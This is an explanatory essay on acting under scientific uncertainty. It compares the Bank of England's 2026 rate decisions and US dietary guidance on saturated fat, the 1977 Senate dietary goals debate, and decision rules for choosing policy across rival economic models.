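# Acting on unresolved science in dietary guidelines and central bank policy

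## What must central banks and dietary authorities decide before the science is settled?

Dietary guidelines are official recommendations about what a population should eat. Monetary policy is what a central bank does to keep prices stable and, in some countries, employment high, mainly by setting a short-term interest rate called the policy rate. Both draw on sciences (nutrition and macroeconomics) in which experts still argue about basic questions of cause and effect. Dietary authorities and central banks must still issue advice and set rates on schedules that don't depend on the progress of the research.

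On 5 November 2026 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) raised its policy rate from 3.75% to 4%, the first rise in more than three years. Conflict between the United States and Iran had pushed up energy prices, and British consumer prices were 3.5% higher in September than a year earlier. Eight of the nine members voted for the rise, Reuters reported in *Bank of England raises rates for first time since 2023*, and the ninth, Catherine Mann, wanted a bigger one. The Bank had found little evidence so far that higher energy prices were spreading into other prices and wages, but it expected them to and raised the rate without waiting for that evidence.

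In January of the same year, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had to decide what to tell Americans about saturated fat, which is abundant in butter, cheese and fatty meat. Senior officials had talked of ending the "war" on it, according to PBS's *Here's what's in new dietary guidelines from the Trump administration*. But in *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, HHS and USDA kept the existing limit of 10% of daily calories. They also acknowledged that "more high-quality research is needed" on which fats best support long-term health.

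Neither body could usefully have waited. Had the MPC held at 3.75% again, as it did in July by six votes to three, borrowers would still have paid a rate that the committee chose. Holding the rate had also loosened policy as inflation rose. Inflation was 2.6% in June and 3.5% in September, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England raises Bank Rate to 4%* (2026), so a policy rate of 3.75% fell from about 1.15% to 0.25% after subtracting inflation. (This is crude, since borrowers care about future inflation rather than last year's, but the direction is right.) Giving no advice on saturated fat would have a similar effect. A school kitchen still has to order whole or skimmed milk, and without a ceiling on saturated fat it would choose by price and habit.

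Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee treat holding interest rates as a choice with its own risks. The *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* records a 5–4 vote to keep the rate at 3.75% rather than cut it. Some members feared that a hasty cut would be damaging to reverse. Others answered that clear proof of a change in the economy's structure always takes a long time to appear, and that a sharp downturn might come first.

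### How a policy rate reaches prices

The Bank of England Act 1998 makes the Bank responsible for deciding how to meet its inflation target (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Summary, December 2025*, 2025). The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK finance minister, sets the target in a letter each year. The target is currently 2% inflation, which means a basket of goods that costs £100 this year should cost about £102 next year. Five of the nine members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee are Bank officials (the governor, three deputy governors and the chief economist), and the Chancellor appoints the other four from outside. Each member answers individually for their vote. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a safeguard, because judgement is hard to evaluate at the time and the Bank therefore wants to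 rely on nine people's judgement rather than one person's.

The equivalent body in the United States is the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) of the Federal Reserve, or Fed. Its twelve voting members are the seven governors of the Fed's board in Washington, whom the US president nominates and the Senate confirms, the head of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the heads of the other eleven regional Reserve Banks, who take turns. Congress gave the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, and the FOMC interprets "stable prices" as 2% inflation. When the goals conflict because unemployment and inflation are both high, the Fed promises a "balanced approach" that considers how far each is from its goal and how long it is likely to stay there. The MPC has a stricter ranking, with price stability as its primary objective.

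The policy rate is roughly what the central bank pays commercial banks on the money they keep with it. When it rises, those banks have less reason to lend cheaply to anyone else, so the rates on their loans and savings accounts rise too. Households with tracker mortgages notice quickly, while those with fixed-rate mortgages generally notice when they refinance, as London Loves Business explained in *Bank of England raises interest rates as Iran conflict reignites inflation fears*. More expensive credit leaves some families with less to spend and discourages some firms from investing or hiring. As sales weaken and jobs become scarcer, it gets harder for firms to raise prices and for workers to win large pay rises.

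Expectations can also keep inflation high after energy prices have settled, because firms that expect high inflation raise their prices sooner and workers who expect it ask for more pay. Economists call these second-round effects. If people trust the central bank to act, that trust alone can prevent some of them. Longer-term borrowing costs also depend on where lenders think the policy rate is heading, so credit can tighten before the committee acts. MPC members noted in February that this was already happening.

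As a rule of thumb, a change in the policy rate has its main effect on inflation after one to two years, though estimates vary a good deal. The effect is delayed because British fixed-rate mortgages commonly run for two or five years, most pay deals come up once a year, and many firms revise their prices only at intervals. In November the Bank did not expect inflation to return to 2% until the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the vote, partly because energy prices would keep it high in the meantime.

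Because of the lag, if the MPC waits until wages are visibly accelerating, its response will take effect a year or more late. If it acts on a forecast instead, it will sometimes raise mortgage costs to prevent an acceleration that was never going to happen.

### What the Dietary Guidelines bind

The Dietary Guidelines for Americans began in 1980 as a brochure. Congress made them a legal requirement in the *National Nutrition Monitoring and Related Research Act of 1990*, and that year's edition was the first with numerical limits for fat and saturated fat, according to HHS and USDA's *History of the Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. The U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture* requires the secretaries of the two departments to publish a report at least every five years. They must base it on "the preponderance of the scientific and medical knowledge" current at the time, so they cannot wait for certainty.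 An Advisory Committee of outside scientists reviews the evidence first, but the secretaries decide what goes in.

Citizens don't have to follow the Dietary Guidelines, and many evidently don't. Barry (2023), in *The Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, a survey for the Congressional Research Service, found no noticeable improvement in the population's diet since 1980. Under the 1990 act, however, federal agencies must promote the guidelines in any food, nutrition or health programme they run. An agency that wants to issue its own dietary advice must first send the text to the two secretaries for a sixty-day review, and it may not publish the advice if both finally disapprove. Federal scientists may still do research and present findings that contradict the official advice, and the act doesn't change the Food and Drug Administration's powers.

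The tighter obligation falls on programmes that serve food. The Nutrition Policy Institute (2026), a University of California research centre, lists those whose nutrition standards must by law align with the Dietary Guidelines:

- the National School Lunch and School Breakfast Programs;
- the Child and Adult Care Food Program;
- WIC, the supplemental nutrition programme for women, infants and children;
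- meal programmes for older people.

Together they feed tens of millions of people a day. The people who write school lunch standards cannot ignore the 10% ceiling, although parents can at home.

It also matters whether the advice is consistent. On a 2,000-calorie diet, the ceiling on saturated fat is 200 calories, or about 22 grams. The 2026 edition recommends three servings of dairy a day, preferably full-fat, and allows butter or beef tallow for cooking. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain about 21 grams, which leaves almost nothing for the meat, cheese and eggs that the edition also encourages. Harvard's Nutrition Source, in *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030*, pointed to the same contradiction between the written limit and the steak and butter in the official picture. The Nutrition Policy Institute added that nine pages are too few for the people who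 have to turn the advice into policy.

Central banks can also correct themselves sooner than dietary authorities can. The MPC and the FOMC each meet eight times a year, while a mistaken sentence in the Dietary Guidelines may stand for five years. Even so, Clare Lombardelli, an MPC member, worried in February that a reversal could damage the Bank's credibility if there were no new shock to explain it.

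### Why decisive experiments are rare

Heart disease takes decades to develop, so a decisive trial of saturated fat would have to randomly assign thousands of people to different diets and keep them there for much of their lives. People do not follow an assigned diet for that long. They also replace whatever they give up, so the result of a trial that cuts butter may depend on what people eat instead. Researchers therefore rely on shorter studies of intermediate signs, such as LDL cholesterol in the blood, and on surveys of people who chose their own diets. Macroeconomists are worse off, because nobody can run Britain's 2026 twice, once with interest rates at 3.75% and once at 4%. Past data are hard to interpret because central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation occur together whatever effect rates have on inflation. The economy may also have changed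 since the data were collected. Dhami and colleagues include uncertainty about the economy's structure among the problems policymakers face, alongside uncertain data and uncertain shocks.

### Four kinds of dispute

Experts can disagree in several ways, and better evidence helps with some kinds of disagreement much more than others. What they disagree about is called a model here, meaning a simplified account, in equations or words, of how causes produce effects. People use models to predict what a policy will do.

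The usual case against saturated fat is that it raises LDL cholesterol, and that lower LDL cholesterol means less heart disease. *Why dietary guidelines should keep saturated fat limits*, from the consumer advocacy group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), makes this case. People who accept both steps can still disagree about where to set the limit. CSPI's *The Facts on Fat* cites the American Heart Association, which recommends getting less than 6% of calories from saturated fat, and the World Health Organization, which says less than 10%. On a 2,000-calorie diet, those limits are about 13 and 22 grams. CSPI counts the two bodies as agreeing, and they do agree that people should limit saturated fat, though not on how much. More data on how risk changes between 6% and 10% could narrow the gap.

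Central banks sometimes have to set policy without knowing which of several rival models to believe, a problem called model uncertainty. The MPC faced a clear case in February 2026. Most members gave some weight to staff research that had found little evidence of a structural change in how British workers and firms bargain over pay. Without such a change, falling inflation should bring pay growth down with it. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, praised the staff's analysis but drew different conclusions from it. He thought that bargaining and productivity had changed, which would make inflation slower to fall and justify a higher policy rate for longer. Alan Taylor proposed testing the structural-change account against the Bank's forecast revisions. Over the previous year, the Bank had repeatedly lowered its inflation forecasts, even while assuming a lower path for the policy rate. Taylor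 argued that the revisions should have gone the other way if inflation were as slow to fall as that account implied. The test is reasonable but not very strong, because forecast revisions are not outcomes. Strikes on Iran then disrupted oil and gas shipments and raised inflation for a reason outside the February argument, which made it much harder to tell which account was right.

Disputes about numbers and disputes about causes can overlap. Megan Greene, also on the MPC, doubted the Bank's estimate of the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without raising inflation. She put more weight on an alternative staff calculation that showed a smaller gap. But she also thought productivity was unlikely to pick up as the forecast assumed, and that judgment depends on what causes productivity to grow.

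Agreement on a number can also hide a disagreement about the model. The Advisory Committee and the two departments both endorsed a 10% limit for saturated fat. But the committee also wanted people to replace saturated fat with unsaturated fat, preferably from plants, and butter with vegetable oil. In HHS's *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, the departments marked the limit as only partly adopted and rejected the advice on butter. On the LDL account, the choice of replacement matters a lot, because polyunsaturated fat itself lowers LDL cholesterol.

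**How much proof action requires.** Two people can agree on the model, and even on the odds, and still vote differently. Let *p* be the probability that second-round effects will arrive, *A* the harm if they arrive and the committee has not raised the policy rate, and *B* the harm of a rise that turns out to be needless. Raising is the better bet when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or in other words when

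*p* > *B* / (*A* + *B*).

The committee should want better than even odds before acting if the two mistakes are equally bad, but a 25% chance is enough if failing to act is three times as bad. In November Andrew Bailey, the governor, could see the argument for another rise unless some news softened the risks. Swati Dhingra and Taylor, who had also voted for the first rise, said they would need stronger evidence of second-round effects before backing more. So if no news came, Bailey would lean towards raising and the other two towards holding. The difference could come from *p* or from the relative size of *A* and *B*, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

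The 1990 act instead uses the word "preponderance" in its instruction on evidence, without defining it for nutrition. In American civil courts, "preponderance of the evidence" means more likely than not. That corresponds to a threshold of one half, which makes sense when the two possible mistakes are about equally harmful. The act does not address how harmful each mistake would be, so in practice the secretaries have to judge that themselves.

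**Whose interests count.** The departments' main stated objection to the Advisory Committee's report was that the committee had used a "health equity lens", meaning that it considered race, ethnicity, culture and income in every question it examined. HHS argued that these factors matter when a government carries out its policy, and that bringing them into the review of evidence reverses the proper order. HHS is partly right, since a person's income does not determine whether butter raises her cholesterol. But whom the advice is for does affect which questions a committee asks and what it accepts as a usable answer. The Nutrition Policy Institute complained that the 2026 edition favours foods that cost a lot per calorie, and no trial can determine how heavily that should weigh against a nutritional advantage. The departments hold that science should first establish the best diet and that later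 policies can deal with affordability. It is hard to see how that would work for a programme such as WIC, which serves low-income mothers and young children and has to follow the Dietary Guidelines.

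## Why did the US Senate issue dietary goals in 1977 over scientists' objections?

On 14 January 1977, Senator George McGovern, chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs, announced six targets for the American diet at a press conference. The committee published them the next month in *Dietary Goals for the United States* (1977). It set numerical targets for fat and saturated fat thirteen years before the official Dietary Guidelines did. McGovern hoped the report would do for food what the Surgeon General's report had done for smoking.

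The Senate committee that issued the goals was set up in 1968 and had worked mostly on hunger. Mark Hegsted, a Harvard professor of nutrition, advised its staff. In *Washington- Dietary Guidelines*, a memoir from the early 1990s, he recalled that the committee was running out of work by the mid-1970s because the food programmes it had promoted were already large. In July 1976 the senators held two days of hearings on diet and "killer diseases", where Hegsted told them that Americans should eat less meat, fat, cholesterol and sugar, and more fruit, vegetables and cereals. The staff's goals were almost the same as his list.

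Federal agencies usually took such questions to the Food and Nutrition Board, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences that had published recommended intakes of nutrients since 1943. Hegsted first thought of sending the draft there, but the Senate was about to abolish McGovern's committee and the Board could not have answered in time, so he and three other outside advisers reviewed it instead. He did not think the report was very strong, and he only removed or changed what seemed wrong or unsupportable. He was writing from memory and dates the draft to June 1977, months after the press conference, so his account of the sequence is unreliable. The printed record also suggests that the committee hurried. It already had recommendations from expert panels in several countries, but it announced its goals on fat and cholesterol more than two weeks before its own hearing on diet and cardiovascular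 disease.

### What changed between the two editions

Meat and egg producers asked for their own hearings, and the Senate Select Committee held them in March and July. It published the second edition of its dietary goals in December.

| | February 1977 | December 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Calories | no goal | eat only as much as you expend; if overweight, eat less and exercise more |
| Carbohydrate | raise to 55–60% of calories | raise starches and "naturally occurring" sugars from 28% to 48% |
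| Sugar | cut by about 40%, to 15% of calories | cut refined and processed sugar by about 45%, to 10% |
| Total fat | cut from 40% to 30% of calories | same |
| Saturated fat | cut to about 10% of calories | same |
| Cholesterol | cut to about 300 mg a day | same, with possible easing for young children, women before menopause and the elderly |
| Salt | cut to about 3 g a day | cut to about 5 g a day |
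| Meat | "decrease consumption of meat and increase consumption of poultry and fish" | eat less animal fat and "choose meats, poultry and fish which will reduce saturated fat intake" |

The new sugar and carbohydrate goals differ from the old ones mostly in definition. The first edition's sugar goal of 15% of calories covered all sugars. The second edition's 10% left out the sugars in fruit, vegetables and milk, which supplied about 6% of calories, so the comparable figure is 16%.

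The committee raised its salt goal from 3 grams a day to 5. It thought that 3 grams was probably justified for people with high blood pressure, but that 5 grams suited everyone else better.

On meat, the committee explained that it had wanted people to eat less fat and did not have enough evidence to recommend less protein. Hegsted still believed that Americans should eat less meat, but he knew there was "very little direct evidence" for this and did not object to the new wording. Beef producers had complained bitterly about the old wording, but the change alone does not prove that the committee gave in to them, because the evidence was also weak.

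The committee also added a caution beside the goals that following them would make better protection from the killer diseases more likely but would not guarantee it. Three of its senators wanted a blunter warning in bold print.

### Hegsted's "why not?"

Hegsted made the case for acting in a short statement at the January press conference. It has four premises.

1. Heart disease, cancer, diabetes and high blood pressure are what kill Americans. (The second edition put deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease at 850,000 a year.)
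2. These diseases are common wherever people eat the rich diet of affluent countries, and the diet contributes to them.
3. Nobody planned that diet. It came about through rising incomes, productive farms and the activities of the food industry.
4. Nobody can identify a risk in eating less meat, fat, cholesterol, sugar and salt and more fruit, vegetables and cereals, whereas the benefits could be important.

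He said the question was therefore "not why should we change our diet but why not?" His question shifted the burden of proof to people who wanted to keep the existing diet, who would now have to show that changing it was dangerous.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. Under the rule in section 1, the less harm a needless change would do (*B*) compared with wrongly doing nothing (*A*), the less probable the benefit has to be. If *A* is 100, the required probability is about 1% when *B* is 1 and 20% when *B* is 25. Hegsted put *B* close to zero, so even weak evidence on heart disease would be enough to justify the change.

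The third premise establishes only that the existing diet had never passed a test of its own. A diet that nobody designed can still have a good record, and Hegsted's opponents pointed out that Americans were living long lives on theirs.

### The objections

E. H. "Pete" Ahrens, a professor of medicine at Rockefeller University, told the committee in March 1977 that advising the whole public was "premature, hence unwise". The American Medical Association wrote in April that the evidence of benefit was not conclusive and that the goals might do harm. According to Hegsted, both wanted doctors to find the people at risk, such as those with high blood cholesterol, and advise them individually.

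Hegsted answered that small changes in many people can prevent more disease than large changes in a few. He estimated that a 5% fall in the average cholesterol level would cut new cases of coronary disease by 10–15%. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 would otherwise develop the disease. A 10% cut would spare ten of them, and the other 990 would have changed their diets without benefit. He accepted this as a feature of all preventive programmes. Doctors used to treating one patient at a time may reasonably find it harder to accept, particularly if the ten prevented cases are only a prediction.

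Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, was more scornful. Hegsted recalled him saying that the Food and Nutrition Board "would never support that kind of nonsense", and Hegsted suspected Handler of choosing Board members who would agree. But Hegsted was hardly neutral. By 1978 he was in charge of nutrition at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), and he admits that he and his deputy agreed to keep the Board from evaluating the goals. The USDA dropped a contract that would have paid for the evaluation.

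The Board went ahead with about $10,000 of its own money and published *Toward Healthful Diets* in May 1980, a few months after the first official Dietary Guidelines. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reprinted the Board's recommendations in its 1984 inquiry, *National Academy of Sciences' Reports on Diet and Health*. The Board told healthy adults to eat a variety of foods, keep a suitable weight and eat 3 to 8 grams of salt a day. It advised cutting fat only for people who were overweight or needed few calories. It set no limit on cholesterol for the general public, because nobody had proved that eating less would reliably lower rates of heart disease.

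Many scientists sided with McGovern. Kaare Norum of the University of Oslo surveyed more than 200 researchers in 23 countries, and the committee reported that 99.9% of them saw a connection between diet and heart disease. (That figure can't be right, since a single dissenter among 200 would lower it to 99.5%.) A smaller share, 91.9%, thought enough was known to recommend a moderate change in diet, so even in this supportive group, some researchers accepted the link but thought too little was known to recommend a change.

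### What the trials had found

Robert Levy, director of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, summarized the evidence for the committee in February 1977. People with high blood cholesterol have more heart attacks, he said, and diet can lower cholesterol by 10–15% in people living ordinary lives. In monkeys, a change of diet could reverse the build-up in the arteries. But none of the human trials had shown fewer heart attacks or deaths in the treated group. Levy thought the trials were at fault because researchers had underestimated how hard such an effect would be to demonstrate, and he still considered prevention the best strategy.

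Zoë Harcombe and colleagues later pooled six of the early trials in *Evidence from randomised controlled trials did not support the introduction of dietary fat guidelines in 1977 and 1983* (2015). The trials had 2,467 participants, all men. Cholesterol fell further in the groups that changed their diet, but 370 men died in those groups and 370 in the comparison groups. Deaths from heart disease were 1% lower with the changed diets (risk ratio 0.989, 95% confidence interval 0.784 to 1.247). Harcombe and colleagues concluded that the trials did not support the advice.

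The usual reply is that these trials were too small and too unrepresentative to settle the matter. The confidence interval supports this, running from about 22% fewer deaths from heart disease to about 25% more. That range easily includes both the 10–15% benefit Hegsted expected for new cases and a harm of the same size. Five of the six trials also recruited men who already had heart disease, and a diet might do little for badly damaged arteries but still slow the damage in healthy people. The trials also provided no evidence about women.

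The reply keeps the theory plausible but provides no evidence that the advice would save lives. The committee knew this evidence was missing by the second edition, which prints Levy's testimony. *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health*, a later and broader critique, traces the early advice on saturated fat mainly to one observational study of 12,763 men in seven countries, which recorded the diets of fewer than 5% of them. This criticism of the study is fair, but it is less fair to the Senate committee, which also relied on animal experiments and on feeding studies that measured cholesterol.

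### A dispute about how much evidence is enough

In 1982 another committee of the National Academy of Sciences published *Diet, Nutrition, and Cancer*, which suggested cutting fat from about 40% to 30% of calories to reduce the risk of cancer. Two years earlier the academy's Food and Nutrition Board had found no basis for such a change. Eleven members of Congress asked the GAO to explain how the academy could have reached both conclusions.

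The cancer committee and the Board reached different conclusions partly because they had different resources and evidence. The committee had about $1 million to spend and produced 460 pages, while the Board had given cancer a page and a half. About a fifth of the publications the committee cited dated from 1980 or later. But GAO investigators concluded that a major cause was a disagreement about what evidence public advice requires. The Board's members wanted dietary advice to meet the standard for a new drug, with proof that it was safe and effective, preferably from trials. The cancer committee was willing to advise a change if laboratory and population studies agreed, the possible benefit was large and nobody had identified a risk. Hegsted had made a similar argument in 1977. The GAO drew these positions mainly from the debate over cancer, but Ahrens and Hegsted had disagreed about heart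 disease in much the same way.

More data would not necessarily end this kind of disagreement. Two scientists might both think there is a 60% chance that eating less saturated fat prevents heart attacks, but one is willing to advise the public at 50% and the other only at 95%. If a new study raised both their estimates to 75%, they would still disagree about the advice. A very large trial with a clear result would bring them to agree, but nobody was likely to run one, for the reasons given in section 1.

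Something like this happened in 1979. The American Society for Clinical Nutrition had asked a panel, with Ahrens as its chairman, to score the evidence linking diet to various diseases from 0 to 100. Hegsted gives the average scores:

- alcohol and liver disease, 88;
- carbohydrate and tooth decay, 87;
- salt, 74;
- dietary cholesterol, 62;
- saturated fat, 58.

The panel deliberately made no recommendations. Hegsted and the other officials preparing the first Dietary Guidelines decided that a score above 50 was reasonable support. If they had drawn the line at 80, the same scores would have supported only the advice on alcohol and tooth decay. The panel members also disagreed about the data (their scores for cholesterol had a standard deviation of 20), but however the officials read the studies, they could not have learned from them where to draw the line.

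A former chairman of the Food and Nutrition Board wanted the GAO to recommend a committee that would decide when evidence is good enough for public policy. The GAO declined. Scientists had told its staff that they would never agree on one standard and that every public health problem was different. They may well have been right, but the GAO's decision left each new panel to set its own standard, often without stating it.

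The drug standard also has a weakness when applied to food. A patient can refuse an unproven drug and take nothing instead, but a person who ignores unproven dietary advice still has to eat, and nobody had run trials of the existing diet either. The Board was right, though, that people tend to take official advice as a promise.

### Was the change really low-risk?

Hegsted claimed only that nobody could identify a risk. The committee went further in its second edition and found that "no physical or mental harm could result" for the general public, apart from groups with special needs such as pregnant women. It rejected some witnesses' warnings about mineral deficiencies, but its exceptions show that it saw some drawbacks. It suggested more eggs for young children and the elderly, who need good protein, and it did not want young children on low-fat milk. It also noted that meat helps to prevent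 anaemia in teenagers and women before menopause. A member of the Food and Nutrition Board told the GAO about a vegetarian who developed a vitamin deficiency after giving up milk and eggs because of public advice on cholesterol. People do misread advice, though this is only one case and the man went well beyond what was recommended.

The foods people would eat instead posed a more serious risk. Both editions recommended replacing some saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, and many households would have taken this to mean margarine in place of butter. Manufacturers hardened vegetable oil for margarine and shortening by hydrogenation, which creates trans fats when it is only partial. Researchers later found that trans fats raise the risk of heart disease. The second edition lists whether hydrogenated oils play a part in heart disease as a question still under investigation. So when the committee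 declared that no harm could result, it knew of a specific way the change might cause harm. This does not show that the advice did more harm than good, since people could also switch to liquid oils. But *B* was not close to zero, and the committee needed better evidence of benefit than Hegsted's argument required.

Critics also blame the advice for obesity, arguing that Americans gave up fat, ate more carbohydrate and got fatter. *United States Dietary Trends Since 1800* reports that butter consumption fell by 68% and lard by 78% between 1909 and 2010, and that obesity and diabetes spread as Americans ate less saturated fat from animals. These trends are weak evidence against the 1977 goals because they begin almost seventy years before the goals were issued, and much else changed over the century. The second edition already describes adults as heavier and fatter than ever before, so Americans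 were gaining weight before the advice could have had any effect.

The committee wanted people to replace fat with fruit, vegetables and whole grains and to cut refined sugar by almost half, which is not the diet critics usually have in mind. From December 1977, it also advised people to eat no more calories than they used. Barry's survey for Congress, described in section 1, found no noticeable improvement in the American diet after 1980, so most people cannot have followed the goals closely. A narrower version of the charge is more plausible. People may have remembered "less fat" and forgotten the rest, and food companies could then sell them low-fat products full of sugar and white flour. To test that, researchers would need to know what people ate in place of the fat, and whether those who cut fat because of the advice gained more weight than similar people who ignored it.

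## How can one decision be drawn from several rival models?

The scientists who argued over the 1977 dietary goals mostly disagreed about whether to act, whereas central bankers often agree to act but disagree about how much. Everyone on a rate-setting committee may want a higher policy rate, but one member's model implies a small rise and another's a very large one, and the committee has to announce a single figure.

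Suppose inflation must fall by 2 percentage points to reach its target. Each percentage point added to the policy rate lowers inflation by 0.25 points in model A and by 0.75 points in model B. (The numbers are made up, and the example ignores lags.) A committee that trusted only A would raise the rate by 8 points, and one that trusted only B would raise it by about 2.7. Suppose also that the harm grows with the square of the miss, so missing the target by 2 points in either direction is four times as bad as missing it by 1.

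### Three ways to choose the rise

The obvious method is to plan with the average of the two effects, 0.5, which gives a rise of 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4 points. Inflation then falls by 1 point if A is right and by 3 if B is right. The average fall is the intended 2 points, but the committee misses its target by a full point either way.

Another method is to minimise the expected loss. If each model has a probability of one half, the expected loss from a rise of *r* points is

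½(2 − 0.25*r*)² + ½(2 − 0.75*r*)² = 4 − 2*r* + 0.3125*r*².

The expected loss is smallest where its slope, −2 + 0.625*r*, equals zero, so the best rise is 3.2 points. That rise gives an expected loss of 0.8, compared with 1 for a rise of 4.

The economist William Brainard made the classic case for this kind of caution. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that the best policy when its effects are uncertain differs significantly from the best policy under certainty. The reason is easier to see if we write the same expected loss as

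(2 − 0.5*r*)² + (0.25*r*)².

The term with 0.5*r* is the average miss. The term with 0.25*r* is the spread of outcomes around that average, and it grows with *r* because a bigger rise magnifies any mistake about what a rise does. Reducing the rise from 4 points to 3.2 adds 0.16 to the loss from the average miss but subtracts 0.36 from the loss from the spread.

A committee could also choose the rise whose worst outcome is least bad, without assigning probabilities to the models. With a rise below 4 points, the larger loss occurs under A, where inflation stays too high. Above 4 points, it occurs under B, where inflation falls too far. The two losses are equal when 2 − 0.25*r* = 0.75*r* − 2, which gives a rise of 4 points.

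| Rise in policy rate | Loss if A is right | Loss if B is right | Expected loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 (trust B alone) | 1.78 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| 3.2 (smallest expected loss) | 1.44 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| 4 (average effect; smallest worst loss) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 (trust A alone) | 0 | 16 | 8 | 16 |

Planning on the average effect and guarding against the worst case give the same answer here only because the two models have equal weight. If the committee thought B was 90% likely, planning on the average effect would give a rise of 2.9 points and minimising expected loss would give 2.7. If it thought A was 90% likely, the figures would be 6.7 and 5.3. The worst-case choice would still be 4, because that method ignores probabilities. This is useful when nobody can defend the probabilities, but it also means that a model hardly anyone believes can change the decision.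 Adding a model C, in which each point lowers inflation by just 0.05, would raise the worst-case choice to 5. A committee minimising expected loss could give C a 1% chance and stay at 3.2.

Sometimes models disagree but lead to the same decision. If A also implied that inflation had to fall by only 1 point, and B that it had to fall by 3, both would call for a rise of exactly 4. It is worth checking for this before arguing about which model is right.

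### When doubt calls for stronger action

Brainard's argument applies when policymakers are unsure how much effect a change in policy will have. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* describes staff research on whether this uncertainty justifies a slower or smoother response to shocks. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the argument to decisions over time and finds that gradual adjustment is best.

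Other kinds of doubt have different effects. Suppose the committee knows that each one-point rise in the policy rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points, but doesn't know whether inflation has to fall by 1 point or 3. The best rise is still 4 points. A smaller rise would leave the spread of outcomes just as wide and move the average outcome further from the target.

Doubt about how long inflation will last can justify a bigger rise. Keep the known effect of 0.5, and suppose that raising the rate costs jobs, with a harm of 0.25*r*². After the rise, excess inflation of 2 − 0.5*r* remains. By the following year it has either vanished or persisted in full, with equal probability, and the committee can't act again in time. The total loss is

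*w*(2 − 0.5*r*)² + 0.25*r*²,

where *w* is 1 for this year plus the square of the share that persists into the next. The best rise works out at 4*w* / (1 + *w*).

A committee that planned on the average share, one half, would use *w* = 1.25 and raise the rate by 2.2 points. But the share is really 0 or 1, and the average of their squares is 0.5, not 0.25. So *w* should be 1.5 and the rise 2.4. Guarding against the worst case means assuming that inflation persists in full, which makes *w* 2 and the rise about 2.7. In each case the extra rise is insurance, since leftover inflation does more harm if it lasts than the average suggests. (If raising the rate cost nothing, the committee would remove all the excess at once and persistence would be irrelevant.)

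A real committee has both doubts at the same time. It can't infer from "we are uncertain" alone whether to do less or more.

### Why the Fed might have delayed

American inflation rose in the late 1960s and remained high until the early 1980s. A common explanation is that officials believed they could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. The natural rate hypothesis holds instead that unemployment falls only temporarily before drifting back to a natural rate. By the early 1970s, average inflation had risen without any fall in average unemployment, and most economists had come to accept this hypothesis. The Fed didn't bring inflation down for another decade.

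Cogley and Sargent (2005), in *The conquest of US inflation*, asked whether model uncertainty could explain the delay. They simulated a central bank that considers three accounts of inflation and unemployment:

- higher inflation lowers unemployment permanently, as Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow suggested in 1960;
- higher inflation lowers unemployment only for a time, a version of the natural rate hypothesis that Solow and James Tobin proposed in 1968;
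- only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, so a predictable policy can't do it at all, as Robert Lucas and Sargent himself argued in the early 1970s.

In Cogley and Sargent's simulation, a central bank re-estimates three models each period with the latest data and updates the probability that each is right. It then sets inflation to minimise its expected loss, which depends on the squares of unemployment and inflation. By the mid-1970s, zero inflation was the best policy under the most probable model. The bank still kept inflation high because a rapid disinflation would have been disastrous under the other two models, to which it still gave some weight.

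Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose delay causes a loss of 4 whichever model is right. Rapid disinflation causes no loss under the likely model and a loss of 100 under an unlikely one. If the unlikely model has a 10% chance of being right, disinflation has an expected loss of 10, so the bank delays even though it is 90% sure that it should act. It will disinflate only when the unlikely model's chance of being right falls below 4%.

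So a bank that weighs its models by probability can end up behaving much like one that plans for the worst case, but evidence can eventually change its policy. A bank that always plans for the worst case would keep guarding against the disaster for as long as the model predicting it was on its list, however badly that model had forecast. Brainard's kind of caution, which comes from uncertainty about the estimates inside a model, cannot explain the delay, because Cogley and Sargent had the simulated bank treat those estimates as certain.

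The simulation shows that officials could have learned the lesson of the early 1970s and still had a coherent reason to wait, but it doesn't show that this was the Fed's reason. Cogley and Sargent accept some truth in other explanations, including doubts about the motives of Arthur Burns, the Fed's chairman for most of the decade. In Primiceri's *Why Inflation Rose and Fell*, policymakers underestimate both the natural rate of unemployment and the persistence of inflation, and that model also fits the post-war record well. Since both models can reproduce the path of inflation, better evidence would have to come from what Fed officials believed at the time.

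The fear of disaster also had some basis, since a recession accompanied the disinflation when Paul Volcker's Fed finally carried it out. If the unlikely models were wrong, they were wrong about the severity and duration of the damage, which a committee can hardly check without trying the policy.

### How the Bank of England combines its models

No central bank is known to set its policy rate with a calculation like the simulated bank's, though Cogley and Sargent note that Alan Blinder compared policies across several models when he was the Fed's vice-chairman. Central banks do routinely combine forecasts. According to *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), often no single method consistently beats a naive forecast over long periods, but combinations do better on average than the method that looked best beforehand. Combining helps because different models' mistakes partly cancel out.

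An average forecast isn't enough to choose a policy, though. In the example above, the average forecast for a 4-point rise is exactly on target, and a committee that saw only that forecast wouldn't learn that both models predict a miss.

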